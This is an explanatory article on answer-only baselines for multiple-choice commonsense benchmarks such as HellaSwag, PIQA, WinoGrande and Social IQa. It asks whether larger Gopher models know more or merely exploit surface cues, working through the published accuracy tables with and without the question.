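# Do larger language models know more, or guess better? Answer-only baselines across model sizes

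## How a model can be tested with the question hidden

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given what came before. Researchers compare such models largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because a machine can mark the answers. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. On questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25%.

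An answer-only baseline is the accuracy a model reaches on a multiple-choice test when the experimenter shows it only the options, without the question. This accuracy should be at chance, but often it is not. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that on two tests of common sense, it rose steadily from the small versions of Gopher, a language model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, to the largest. How to interpret this rise depends a good deal on how a model produces an answer, who wrote the options, and what earlier researchers learned by hiding half the input from much simpler programs.

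### Scoring an option

The usual method with a plain language model does not involve asking it for an answer. The experimenter appends each option in turn to the question and reads off how probable the model makes that option's text. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question $x$ and an option $y$ made of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

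Each $p$ is the probability the model gives to one token after reading the question and the tokens before it. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so a score closer to zero is better, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by $n$ keeps short options from winning too often, since every extra token adds another negative term. Hoffmann and colleagues used this rule, as OpenAI had for its GPT-3 model in 2020. The procedure is zero-shot when the model gets no worked examples and no training on the task.

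Hiding the question means deleting $x$ and changing nothing else:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

An invented item shows the difference. The question is the unfinished sentence "The soup was too hot, so Ana", the right option is "let it cool" and the wrong one is "ate it". Suppose each word is one token and the model gives the following probabilities (logarithms are natural).

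| Option | Question | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let it cool | shown | 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 | −3.22 | −1.07 |
| ate it | shown | 0.05, 0.40 | −3.91 | −1.96 |
| let it cool | hidden | 0.01, 0.10, 0.02 | −10.82 | −3.61 |
| ate it | hidden | 0.01, 0.10 | −6.91 | −3.45 |

The right option scores much higher than the wrong one when the model sees the question, but slightly lower when the question is hidden. Without the division by length, the two scores with the question hidden would be far apart. Suppose the wrong option, called a distractor, had been carelessly written as "ate it soup". If the model gives the last token a probability of 0.0001, the distractor's score without the question falls to −5.37, and the right option wins even though the model hasn't seen the question. The bad grammar is a surface cue, a feature that correlates with whether an option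 is correct but isn't what the test is meant to measure.

With the question hidden, a model can rate some options far more likely than others and still score at chance, provided those preferences are unrelated to which option is right. Hoffmann and colleagues write that, ideally, every option should be equally likely once the question is gone, which is stricter than necessary.

Dividing by $n$ does not fully correct for length. Later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict, so longer options tend to get better averages. In their audit *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on HellaSwag with the question shown. It got 72% right when the correct option was the longest and 59% otherwise. But the correct option is the longest in only 23% of HellaSwag questions and the shortest in another 23%,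 both close to the 25% expected by chance. The bias therefore changes which questions a model gets right more than how many. Hoffmann and colleagues tried always picking the longest option on their benchmarks and did about as well as random guessing.

### Two forms of the baseline

The procedure above is the likelihood form of the answer-only baseline. The model scores each option separately, and the experimenter then compares the scores. A second form, the choices-only prompt, gives the model all the options at once. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave models four lettered choices followed by the word "Answer", with the question line left out, and the model had to write a letter. The test was few-shot, with between 5 and 25 solved examples in the same format placed first, depending on the benchmark.

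The two forms can detect different cues. The likelihood form picks up anything that makes a single option more or less probable as text, such as bad grammar, odd phrasing, or a claim that is false whatever the question was. Balepur and colleagues call these cues individual priors and distinguish them from group dynamics, where the model judges an option by comparing it with the others. If three options are odd numbers and the fourth is even, the even one stands out, though nothing about it is suspicious alone. A model that sees all four options might also infer the missing question and then answer it. The likelihood form cannot detect either of these because the model never sees the options together.

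The choices-only prompt demands more of a model than the likelihood form does. The model has to understand the format and reply with a valid letter, and weak models often fail at that. Balepur and colleagues credited an invalid reply with 0.25, as if the model had guessed. Chizhov and colleagues, who also shuffled the options, used this format only with models of about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reasoning that smaller ones are less likely to produce a usable reply. A choices-only score can therefore rise from a small model to a large one partly because the large one follows instructions better. The likelihood form doesn't require a reply, so the same measurement works at 44 million parameters and at 280 billion.

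The two forms can also give quite different results in practice. Chizhov and colleagues ran both on HellaSwag with two models of the same size, and the accuracies without the question can be worked out from their breakdown of right and wrong predictions. Qwen 2.5 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores about 62% in the likelihood form and 70% with the choices-only prompt. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, does better in the likelihood form, with about 65% against 50%. All four figures are well above the 25% expected by chance, but a result from one form should not be used in place of a result from the other.

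### Four tests of common sense

Most of the evidence on size comes from four 2019 benchmarks that test everyday knowledge of objects and people. They differ in who or what wrote the answer options, and this difference matters more than the subject.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Questions in the public validation set | Source of the correct answer | Source of the distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
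| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 10,042 | Existing captions and how-to articles | A 2018 language model |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 1,267 | A name or object in a crowd worker's sentence | The other name or object in it |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 1,954 | Crowd workers | Crowd workers, some of them answering a different question |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 1,838 | Crowd workers | The same workers, spoiling their own answer |

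The number of questions in a benchmark determines how far above chance a score must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. On WinoGrande's 1,267 questions, a model that guesses at random will quite often score two points above or below 50%, and occasionally three. On HellaSwag, which has more questions, luck rarely moves the score by even one point.

**HellaSwag** presents the start of a scene or a passage of instructions, and the model must pick what comes next. In one item, a bearded man talks to a camera and pulls faces. The right ending is that he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In the wrong endings, he eats on a ladder while still talking, rubs down somebody's face and leads into a man playing another person's flute, or scrubs the floor by way of a washer and dryer. The right endings read better because they come from real text, either the next caption of a video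 or the next lines of a WikiHow article, while GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, generated the wrong ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, kept the generated endings that BERT, a 2018 Google model, could not tell from real ones (adversarial filtering), and crowd workers removed any that seemed realistic. The remaining wrong endings therefore seemed implausible to people, but they had been filtered against only one model.

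Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate the whole HellaSwag validation set. It flagged grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the correct endings and in at least one distractor for 68.6% of questions. Each question has three distractors, so if errors occurred independently, 68.6% would correspond to about 32% per distractor. Grammar is therefore a fairly modest cue, and it doesn't account for the ladder and the flute, which are grammatical enough.

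**WinoGrande** descends from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. To build it, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which one word flips the answer. In one example, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so he had *less* time to get ready for school. "He" is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes the answer Samuel. Each name is right in one sentence and wrong in the other, so nobody has to invent a distractor, and a model that picks "Robert" both times gets only one right. Filtering later removed one sentence from some pairs, leaving about a third of the questions in the filtered set without a twin.

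In the released version, a blank replaces the pronoun. A name alone gives the model no basis for choosing, so Hoffmann and colleagues scored the text from the filled-in name to the end of the sentence. For the school item, this means comparing "Robert had less time to get ready for school" with the same words after "Samuel". The model still sees part of the question, which makes the baseline more generous than on the other three benchmarks. Sometimes that part is enough to identify the answer. In the example that Hoffmann and colleagues print, someone who had a GPS and a map gets lost when one of them "got turned off", which can only be the GPS. Such items are evidently rare, since models that Sakaguchi and colleagues had earlier trained on just the words around the blank scored 51.9% and 50.0% on the test set.

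**Social IQa** is about motives, feelings and what people do next. In one example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The options are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Social IQA*, had crowd workers write the situations, questions and correct answers. Some distractors are wrong answers that the same workers wrote by hand, and others are correct answers to a different question about the same situation. For example, a worker asked what Alex needed to do *before* the accident might write "have slippery hands", which makes sense but doesn't answer the original question. These switched answers were meant to match the style of correct answers, and by a measure of emotional tone they came closer than the handwritten distractors did.

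**PIQA** pairs a practical goal with two ways of reaching it. In one question, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band or to do the same with a tin can. To build *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers a page from instructables.com, a site of do-it-yourself projects, and had them write a goal, a solution and a "trick", meaning a similar answer that would go wrong. In roughly 60% of questions the two options differ by only one or two words, and correct and incorrect solutions both average 21.3 words. These similarities rule out the cruder cues, and the researchers then filtered out items whose correct answer a simple classifier could detect from BERT's internal representations. But a wrong option can still be implausible on its own, so a reader who never sees the goal can reject the tin can because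 it can't be inflated.

### Hypothesis-only models

The practice of hiding half the input comes from natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, the field's dominant dataset, Stanford researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral one was that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was *not* taking money for any of the sticks.

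Across several hundred thousand examples, the workers' writing habits become visible. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers tended to use negation to write a contradiction, a purpose clause or an extra adjective to write a neutral sentence, and vaguer words ("animal" for "dog") to write an entailment. They use the term "annotation artefact" for a pattern like these, left in a dataset by the way it was written. They trained an off-the-shelf classifier on the hypotheses alone, giving it only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

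In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten inference datasets. On six of them it scored higher than always guessing the most common label would, with 69.0% on SNLI. They proposed that every new dataset should come with such a baseline. They also cited an earlier test in which a program chooses between two endings to a four-sentence story. A classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings had the best score at the time.

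Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, applied the check to SWAG, the multiple-choice common-sense test that preceded HellaSwag. Each SWAG question mixes a real video caption with three machine-written ones. After someone lifts a piñata, for example, one ending has it fall on the ground and another says it "bounces bigger than a third". They trained BERT on SWAG twice. It scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% with the four endings alone, so it kept about four fifths of its advantage over chance without the context. They took the 10.9-point difference as a sign that the model had some grasp of the situation. Zellers and colleagues then removed the context and also put the words of every ending in random order, and BERT still scored 60.4%.

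That last figure helps explain why researchers came to treat accuracy above chance as a sign of artefacts. The tasks depend on a relation between two pieces of text, so a program that sees only one piece must be using something else to beat chance, and here it could do so even with the sentences scrambled. The researchers could usually identify the cues, such as negations in SNLI or garbled captions in SWAG. The full models seemed to rely on them too. When Gururangan and colleagues retested three leading inference systems, with the premise restored, on the SNLI items that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, the best system's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%.

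All of these programs, however, had trained on the datasets they were tested on, and could learn the workers' habits from thousands of labelled examples. A zero-shot language model has had no such training, so the likelihood form detects only cues that make an option more probable as ordinary text. On Social IQa, for example, BERT reached 45.5% in the tests of Sap and colleagues after training on the answers alone, while the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, which had not been trained on the dataset, stayed within four points of chance. A low zero-shot score therefore does not prove that a benchmark is free of artefacts.

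A high answer-only score is harder to interpret. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the older interpretation and attributed high scores to cues and artefacts that "make the correct answer a priori more probable". That was almost the only plausible explanation for a classifier that counts words. But a model trained on much of the web might give a low score to a sentence about inflating a tin can either because the sentence is unusual or because the model has learned that cans do not inflate. Poliak and colleagues had allowed for this in 2018. They wrote that a program that does well on hypotheses alone must be using background knowledge, and that if this knowledge is about the world, using it may be a legitimate part of understanding language. They objected to programs using statistical quirks of the dataset.

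## Three readings of answer-only scores that rise with size

If answer-only scores rise with model size merely because larger models are better at spotting quirks in the test, some of their apparent gains in common sense are not real. Researchers have defended three readings of the rise. On the cue reading, larger models exploit surface cues better. On the knowledge reading, the score may rise because larger models know more, since a model can use the knowledge being tested to answer without seeing the question. On the benchmark reading, the score is evidence about the test, and only weak evidence of how a model answers when it can see the question.

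The same researcher's work can support all three readings. Rachel Rudinger of the University of Maryland co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed a hypothesis-only baseline for every new inference dataset, and has since co-written papers that support the other two readings.

### Better at guessing

Larger versions of Gopher did better on all four commonsense benchmarks with the question shown, but on HellaSwag and PIQA they also did better with the question hidden. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are "also better at exploiting potential surface cues and annotation artefacts". They accept that full accuracy, meaning accuracy with both question and options shown, improved by more than the answer-only baseline did. They object that researchers had been crediting the whole improvement to common sense.

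Size might help with cues because a language model learns to predict text, and much of what makes text predictable is grammar, register and habits of phrasing. A model that predicts better is also more sensitive to clumsy phrasing, whether or not it understands the scene. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues suspected something like this on HellaSwag, where style alone might separate the human-written endings from the machine-written ones. They also noticed that larger models tended to score higher on the choices-only prompt, and cautioned that more capable models may use artefacts to a higher degree. If so, a benchmark can get worse without anyone changing it, because newer models can pick up cues that earlier ones missed.

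Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, take the argument further. Answering a question $Q$ means producing, from $Q$ alone, a member of the set $\mathcal{A}_Q$ of all correct answers. A multiple-choice test gives the model one member of that set, $a$, along with some wrong answers $w_1, \ldots, w_n$. The model only has to separate $a$ from the rest, and it can use any difference between them, even one unrelated to $Q$. Chandak and colleagues doubt that accuracy on such a test reflects the ability to answer questions, because a model that beats chance with the question hidden "does not even know what question it is answering". They are mainly concerned with using multiple choice to judge models that people rely on to write answers. The concern is weaker for a benchmark meant only to test whether a model can tell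 a sensible action from a foolish one.

### Knowing what cannot be true

One PIQA question asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. In the right solution, you squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release, which creates suction. In the wrong one, you press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing, which creates suction. Even with the goal hidden, a reader can tell that the second solution is wrong, because pushing does not create suction. The two solutions are about equally long and equally grammatical, so a reader who picks the right one has used physical common sense, which is what PIQA tests.

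In another item, the two answers are to put a solid seal or a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner before turning it on. A sealed vacuum cleaner picks up nothing, whatever the goal. A reader might also infer from the hair net that someone is trying to recover a small object, and the hidden goal is indeed to find something lost on the carpet.

Such pairs result from the instructions Bisk and colleagues gave their crowd workers. The wrong solution had to sound reasonable but fail, often because of a subtle misunderstanding of physics, and workers had to avoid obvious swaps such as motor oil for cooking oil. A solution that fails because of physics will often fail whatever the goal is.

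In the likelihood form of the baseline, a model that has learned how suction works should assign a lower probability to "keep pushing, which creates suction" than to the alternative. If larger models learn more facts of this kind, their answer-only scores should rise on any benchmark whose distractors are false in themselves, even one with no surface cues. The rise that Hoffmann and colleagues reported is therefore consistent with growing knowledge as well as growing sensitivity to style, and doesn't by itself show which is responsible.

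Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) make a similar case for the choices-only prompt in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They compare the model to a student with partial knowledge who makes an informed guess. The student might rule out a food chain in which spiders eat grass, notice that three of the options are non-renewable resources, or guess the missing question and answer that. These strategies use the skills the test is meant to measure, or other skills, whereas picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number does not. Balepur et al. argue that because both kinds of strategy raise the same score, choices-only accuracy cannot by itself show that a model or a dataset is flawed.

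Chizhov and colleagues disagree, writing that HellaSwag only requires a model to choose the most plausible text, which does not necessarily reflect commonsense reasoning. Part of this dispute is over what "common sense" means. Knowing that pushing does not create suction counts if the term covers general knowledge of the world, but not if it means working out what follows from a particular situation, which a model cannot do without seeing the situation.

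### What balancing would remove

Dataset builders often respond to cues by balancing, which means adding or removing items until some feature no longer predicts the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can never fully succeed and that full success would be undesirable. They start from a requirement on single words. For every word $w$ and every label $y$ in the set of labels $Y$,

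$$p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

so that no word makes any label more likely than another. Their toy training set for judging the sentiment of a text meets the requirement.

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so single words are useless as cues. But a model can still memorise pairs of words, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs as well. In this table, that means adding each text again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn because the pairs carry all the information about the labels. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree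 of balancing removes all the misleading patterns and keeps the useful ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone should want a dataset balanced so that exceptions are as common as the rule, because it would teach a model no defaults. Readers depend on defaults, since most texts leave out much of their context. For example, readers assume that most people are glad of a gift, that elephants are taller than zebras, and that if a statue won't fit into a suitcase, the statue is probably too big. Each of these has exceptions, such as an unwanted gift. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that defaults can mislead, as when people take Istanbul for the capital of Turkey, and they would rather models had no default for social stereotypes. They also accept that balancing removes some misleading patterns and can help models generalise.

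Their argument concerns training data and is weaker when applied to a test. Deleting questions about gifts from a benchmark doesn't remove what a model has already learned about gifts from the web. WinoGrande's twin sentences also show that a builder can balance the options and still require knowledge. Robert and Samuel are each the right answer to one sentence, and matching them correctly requires knowing that a late riser has less time. A balanced test does lose the items in which the sensible default is the right answer. That loss matters for a benchmark of common sense, and it is a reason not to insist on an answer-only score at chance. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves call the bias "sometimes inevitable".

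### Evidence about the test

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue against the common dismissal of inference models trained on flawed datasets. They call hypothesis-only and similar baselines "agnostic warning signs". A high score shows that models might be ignoring the context, but it does not prove that they are. In their thought experiment, a person is trained on examples that contain giveaways. If the trainer withholds half of each example, the person has to rely on the giveaways, but a person who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

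Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) give a more technical reason in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A model trained on hypotheses alone is a different model from one trained on premises and hypotheses together. Its score shows that the hypotheses carry information about the labels, but not what the other model does with that information. This objection does not apply to Gopher, because Hoffmann and colleagues ran the same model with and without the question. Elazar and colleagues' second objection does apply. Half the usual input is unfamiliar to a model, so its answers may not reveal how it normally behaves. This is perhaps less of a problem for the likelihood form than for the choices-only prompt, since a passage with no beginning is more ordinary than a list of options with no question.

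A high answer-only score casts doubt on the benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability its makers say it measures. If models can pick HellaSwag's endings without the context, as Chizhov and colleagues argue, then a high score on HellaSwag does not show that a model can reason from context. A low answer-only score does not show that a benchmark is valid either, even if the model was trained on the dataset. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset that has one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral and A with F means contradiction, while C and E pair with the same three letters in a different order. Neither code word predicts the label alone, so every partial-input baseline stays at chance, but a model that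 sees both can get every item right without reading the sentences.

The benchmark reading cannot fully explain the rise with size. HellaSwag is the same for the smallest and largest Gopher models, so the rise must come from differences between the models. Chandak and colleagues point out that any one classifier's answer-only accuracy gives only a lower bound on how separable the options are. Larger models may find more of the existing differences between the options, but this doesn't show whether those differences are in style or in truth.

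### Where the readings part

All three readings can be true of the same benchmark, and even of the same item. "Keep pushing, which creates suction" may be improbable both because it is false and because hardly anyone writes it. The benchmark reading rules out only inferring how a model answers with the question from its success without it. The remaining disagreement is about five questions.

The choice between readings matters more when more of the gain from scale appears without the question. On Social IQa, the answer-only score stays near chance at every model size, so the choice makes little difference. On a benchmark where that score rises almost as fast as full accuracy, the explanation for the gain depends almost entirely on which reading is right.

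It is also unclear whether subtracting the baseline isolates knowledge. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging models by the gap between full accuracy and answer-only accuracy. If the knowledge reading is right, this gap understates what a model knows, because a model that solves the egg item by physics alone gets no credit for it. The code words of Feng and colleagues show that the gap can also overstate knowledge, since some cues are visible only when the question and options appear together. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, reject the subtraction for a different reason. A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it, so the difference does not show how the model would do without shortcuts, meaning ways of reaching the answer that bypass the ability under test.

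It is also unclear how models succeed when they see only the answers. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because soda is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. They count a correct answer as a shortcut only when the question the model infers does not match the original. By that rule, rejecting the egg distractor on physical grounds without guessing the goal would also be a shortcut, which a defender of the knowledge reading would dispute. Even when the inferred question matches, the model may have memorised it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) have models rebuild hidden medical exam questions from their options and treat success as a sign of memorisation, though they grant that distinctive options may allow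 a model to infer the question.

The cue reading also requires that models use the cues when they can see the question. If they don't, guessing skill adds nothing to full accuracy, and the rise in full accuracy is genuine no matter how high the answer-only score is. Chandak and colleagues concede that models might not use the shortcuts in this setting, and Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on such patterns varies mainly with the dataset.

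Finally, removing stylistic cues by adversarial filtering may also remove some of what the score owes to knowledge. The method selects items and distractors by how easily a model tells right from wrong, and a model may find a distractor easy to reject because it is clumsy or because it is false. If builders could remove every difference of style and nothing else, knowledge would be the leading candidate to explain whatever remained of the answer-only score.

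## How much of the gain from scale appears without the question

In the Gopher experiment, Li, Hoffmann and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the question at six model sizes. On PIQA, nearly three quarters of the gain from scale also appears when the question is hidden, and on HellaSwag about three fifths does. On WinoGrande and Social IQa, the share is about a tenth, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

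### Six models trained on the same text

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced six models in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained all six on MassiveText, a collection of web pages, news, books and code, so Li and colleagues attribute any difference in accuracy between them to size. DeepMind had also removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the larger models did well by remembering the answers.

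The main comparison is zero-shot and uses the likelihood form of the baseline. For Social IQa, Li and colleagues rewrote each question as the beginning of a statement. In one item, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the question is how you would describe Tracy. The options are "very generous", "giving" and "selfish". With the question shown, the model is given the story and "Tracy is", and scores each option as the continuation. With the question hidden, it scores each option alone, and nothing in the three phrases indicates which one is right.

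The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the question hidden and then with it shown.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 / 28.0 | 60.2 / 62.6 | 48.5 / 51.3 | 35.5 / 42.0 |
| 117 million | 29.2 / 33.5 | 62.1 / 65.5 | 50.8 / 52.0 | 36.1 / 43.7 |
| 417 million | 35.6 / 44.1 | 65.9 / 70.9 | 49.9 / 52.2 | 36.0 / 45.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2 / 56.7 | 68.4 / 74.4 | 49.7 / 58.1 | 35.8 / 46.9 |
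| 7.1 billion | 50.4 / 69.5 | 70.0 / 77.4 | 52.4 / 64.6 | 36.9 / 48.1 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 / 79.1 | 73.2 / 80.5 | 50.8 / 71.1 | 36.3 / 50.2 |
| *Chance* | *25* | *50* | *50* | *33.3* |

With the question shown, accuracy rises with each increase in model size on all four benchmarks. With it hidden, accuracy still rises each time on HellaSwag and PIQA but hardly changes on WinoGrande and Social IQa. WinoGrande's answer-only scores are all within 2.5 points of the 50% expected from guessing. Social IQa's are two to four points above chance at every size, so its options do contain some clues to the answer, but the largest model benefits barely more from them than the smallest.

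### Splitting the gain

Write $F$ for full accuracy, $A$ for answer-only accuracy and $G = F - A$ for the gap. The change in full accuracy between two model sizes is then the sum of two other changes:

$$\Delta F = \Delta A + \Delta G$$

From the smallest model to the largest, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain in full accuracy | Gain in answer-only accuracy | Growth of the gap | Share of the gain that the baseline matches |
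|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51.1 | 31.2 | 19.9 | 61% |
| PIQA | 17.9 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 73% |
| WinoGrande | 19.8 | 2.3 | 17.5 | 12% |
| Social IQa | 8.2 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 10% |

This is arithmetic on the published table, and it doesn't show what caused the gains. The HellaSwag row doesn't establish that 31.2 of the 51.1 points came from guessing, or even that the same questions are involved. Gopher gets 57.0% of HellaSwag right with the question hidden and 79.1% with it shown, so the share it gets right both ways could be anywhere from 36.1% to 57.0%. The overlap is probably large. When Chizhov and colleagues compared answers item by item on more recent models, the models got only 1% to 6% of HellaSwag questions right with the question hidden but wrong with it shown. But a model can still reach the same answer by rejecting a clumsy distractor when the question is hidden and by following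 the story when it is shown.

Results on single items also follow model size less closely than the averages do. Li and colleagues describe a Social IQa item in which Kai gives Skylar a gift to test the waters before asking for a date. The correct next step is to find out whether Skylar returns the feeling. They list the models with 417 million, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters as getting this right, but not the 1.4 billion model. All six models missed a WinoGrande item that asks who "ended up going to jail" after Sarah beat Tanya until she was unrecognisable.

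The paper's description of the gap doesn't quite match its table. Li and colleagues report a substantial improvement on WinoGrande and smaller ones on HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA. But in the table, HellaSwag's gap grows by 19.9 points, from 2.2 to 22.1, while WinoGrande's grows by 17.5, from 2.8 to 20.3. The order reverses when growth is measured from the 117-million-parameter model, with WinoGrande's gap growing by 19.1 points and HellaSwag's by 17.8. WinoGrande also gains much more in the last step, from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion.

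By luck, the smallest model's answer-only score on WinoGrande is 1.5 points below chance, which makes its gap look larger and leaves less room for the gap to grow. If the baseline is set at 50% for every size, WinoGrande's gap grows by 19.8 points, practically the same as HellaSwag's, so the two benchmarks are best treated as tied. Grouping HellaSwag with PIQA and Social IQa understates how much the question came to matter on HellaSwag, which has both the largest rise in the baseline and one of the two largest increases in the gap.

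PIQA is the least favourable case for the view that scale improves common sense. Li and colleagues write that full accuracy gains more from size than the answer-only baseline does, which is true between the smallest model and the largest. But between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a fortyfold increase, PIQA's full accuracy rises by 3.1 points and its answer-only accuracy by 3.2. With 1,838 questions, the gap between the two accuracies could easily be off by a point at either size, so the true gap may have grown or shrunk a little. Still, there is no sign here that the larger model makes better use of the goal.

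PIQA is also the benchmark where the baseline's gain most plausibly reflects knowledge, so those 13 points may include much of what the test was meant to measure, though the split doesn't show how much.

WinoGrande is easier to interpret. Its twin sentences were meant to prevent models from finding the answer from the options alone, and the answer-only baseline stays flat. Full accuracy still rises from 51.3% to 71.1%, so on this test at least, larger models make better use of the context. The three smallest models are indistinguishable from guessing even with the whole sentence, and almost the entire gain comes above 417 million parameters. By that size, HellaSwag's answer-only score had already risen by nearly ten points, so picking a HellaSwag ending without the context is apparently easier to learn than solving WinoGrande.

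### A fairly constant share

A larger model might depend more on the options than a smaller one, or it might simply be better at everything. The table allows a rough check. Subtract chance, $c$, from both accuracies and take the ratio:

$$r = \frac{A - c}{F - c}$$

Let $r$ be the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that it also reaches without the question. On PIQA, $r$ is 81% for the smallest model and 78%, 76%, 75%, 73% and 76% for the five larger ones, in order of size. On HellaSwag, the larger models have values of 49%, 55%, 57%, 57% and 59%. The smallest model's value there is 27%, but this means little because its scores with and without the question are both within about three points of chance.

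From 417 million parameters upwards, the share hardly changes, although full accuracy on HellaSwag nearly doubles. Larger models are better at picking the correct answer without the question, as Li and colleagues say, but they are also better with it, in roughly the same proportion. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that guesswork makes up more of the score as models grow.

One would expect a constant share if a single improvement, such as better prediction of which text is likely, raised both scores. That improvement could be knowledge about the world, sensitivity to style, or both. The ratio doesn't show which, and it shares the split's weakness of comparing totals rather than the reasons behind them.

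### Solved examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues also tested the models few-shot, with 1, 10 or 64 solved examples, and averaged each result over five to ten runs with different examples. For Gopher, 64 examples raised accuracy by 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on PIQA, 3.5 on WinoGrande and 7.3 on Social IQa. A single example did not raise accuracy on any of the four and slightly lowered it on three. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Social IQa to the benchmark's unnatural wording. Its answers are harder for Gopher to predict than those of the other benchmarks, and the examples show what kind of text to predict.

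On Social IQa, only the larger models benefit from examples. With 64 examples, the smallest model drops from 42.0% to 40.9%, while Gopher climbs from 50.2% to 57.5%. The gain from scale is therefore 16.6 points, about twice the zero-shot gain of 8.2. We can't tell how much of this gain would appear without the question, because the paper gives no answer-only baseline with examples. A large model may learn the format of the task from the examples, but it may also learn something about how the crowd workers wrote their answers. BERT's score after training on the answers alone showed that the workers' writing does contain such habits. Sixty-four examples are far fewer than BERT had, so the format is the more likely explanation, but confirming it would take an answer-only baseline.

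### Limits of the Gopher experiment

Li and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only multiple-choice questions, one family of models, and models trained only on text. They lacked the computing power and the access to other large models to repeat the work more widely. They expected the results to carry over because language models behave "very similarly on various benchmarks". As partial support, they cited the full accuracies of a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, which scored 80.2% on HellaSwag, 82% on PIQA and 73% on WinoGrande. These scores are one to two points above Gopher's, but there are no answer-only scores for the 530-billion-parameter model.

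The experiment also has only one model at each size, so it doesn't show how much two 7-billion-parameter models with different random starting points would differ. All the figures come from one scoring rule, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of rule can change accuracy considerably. The extrapolation from these six points to the size at which a model would match people is subject to all of these limits.

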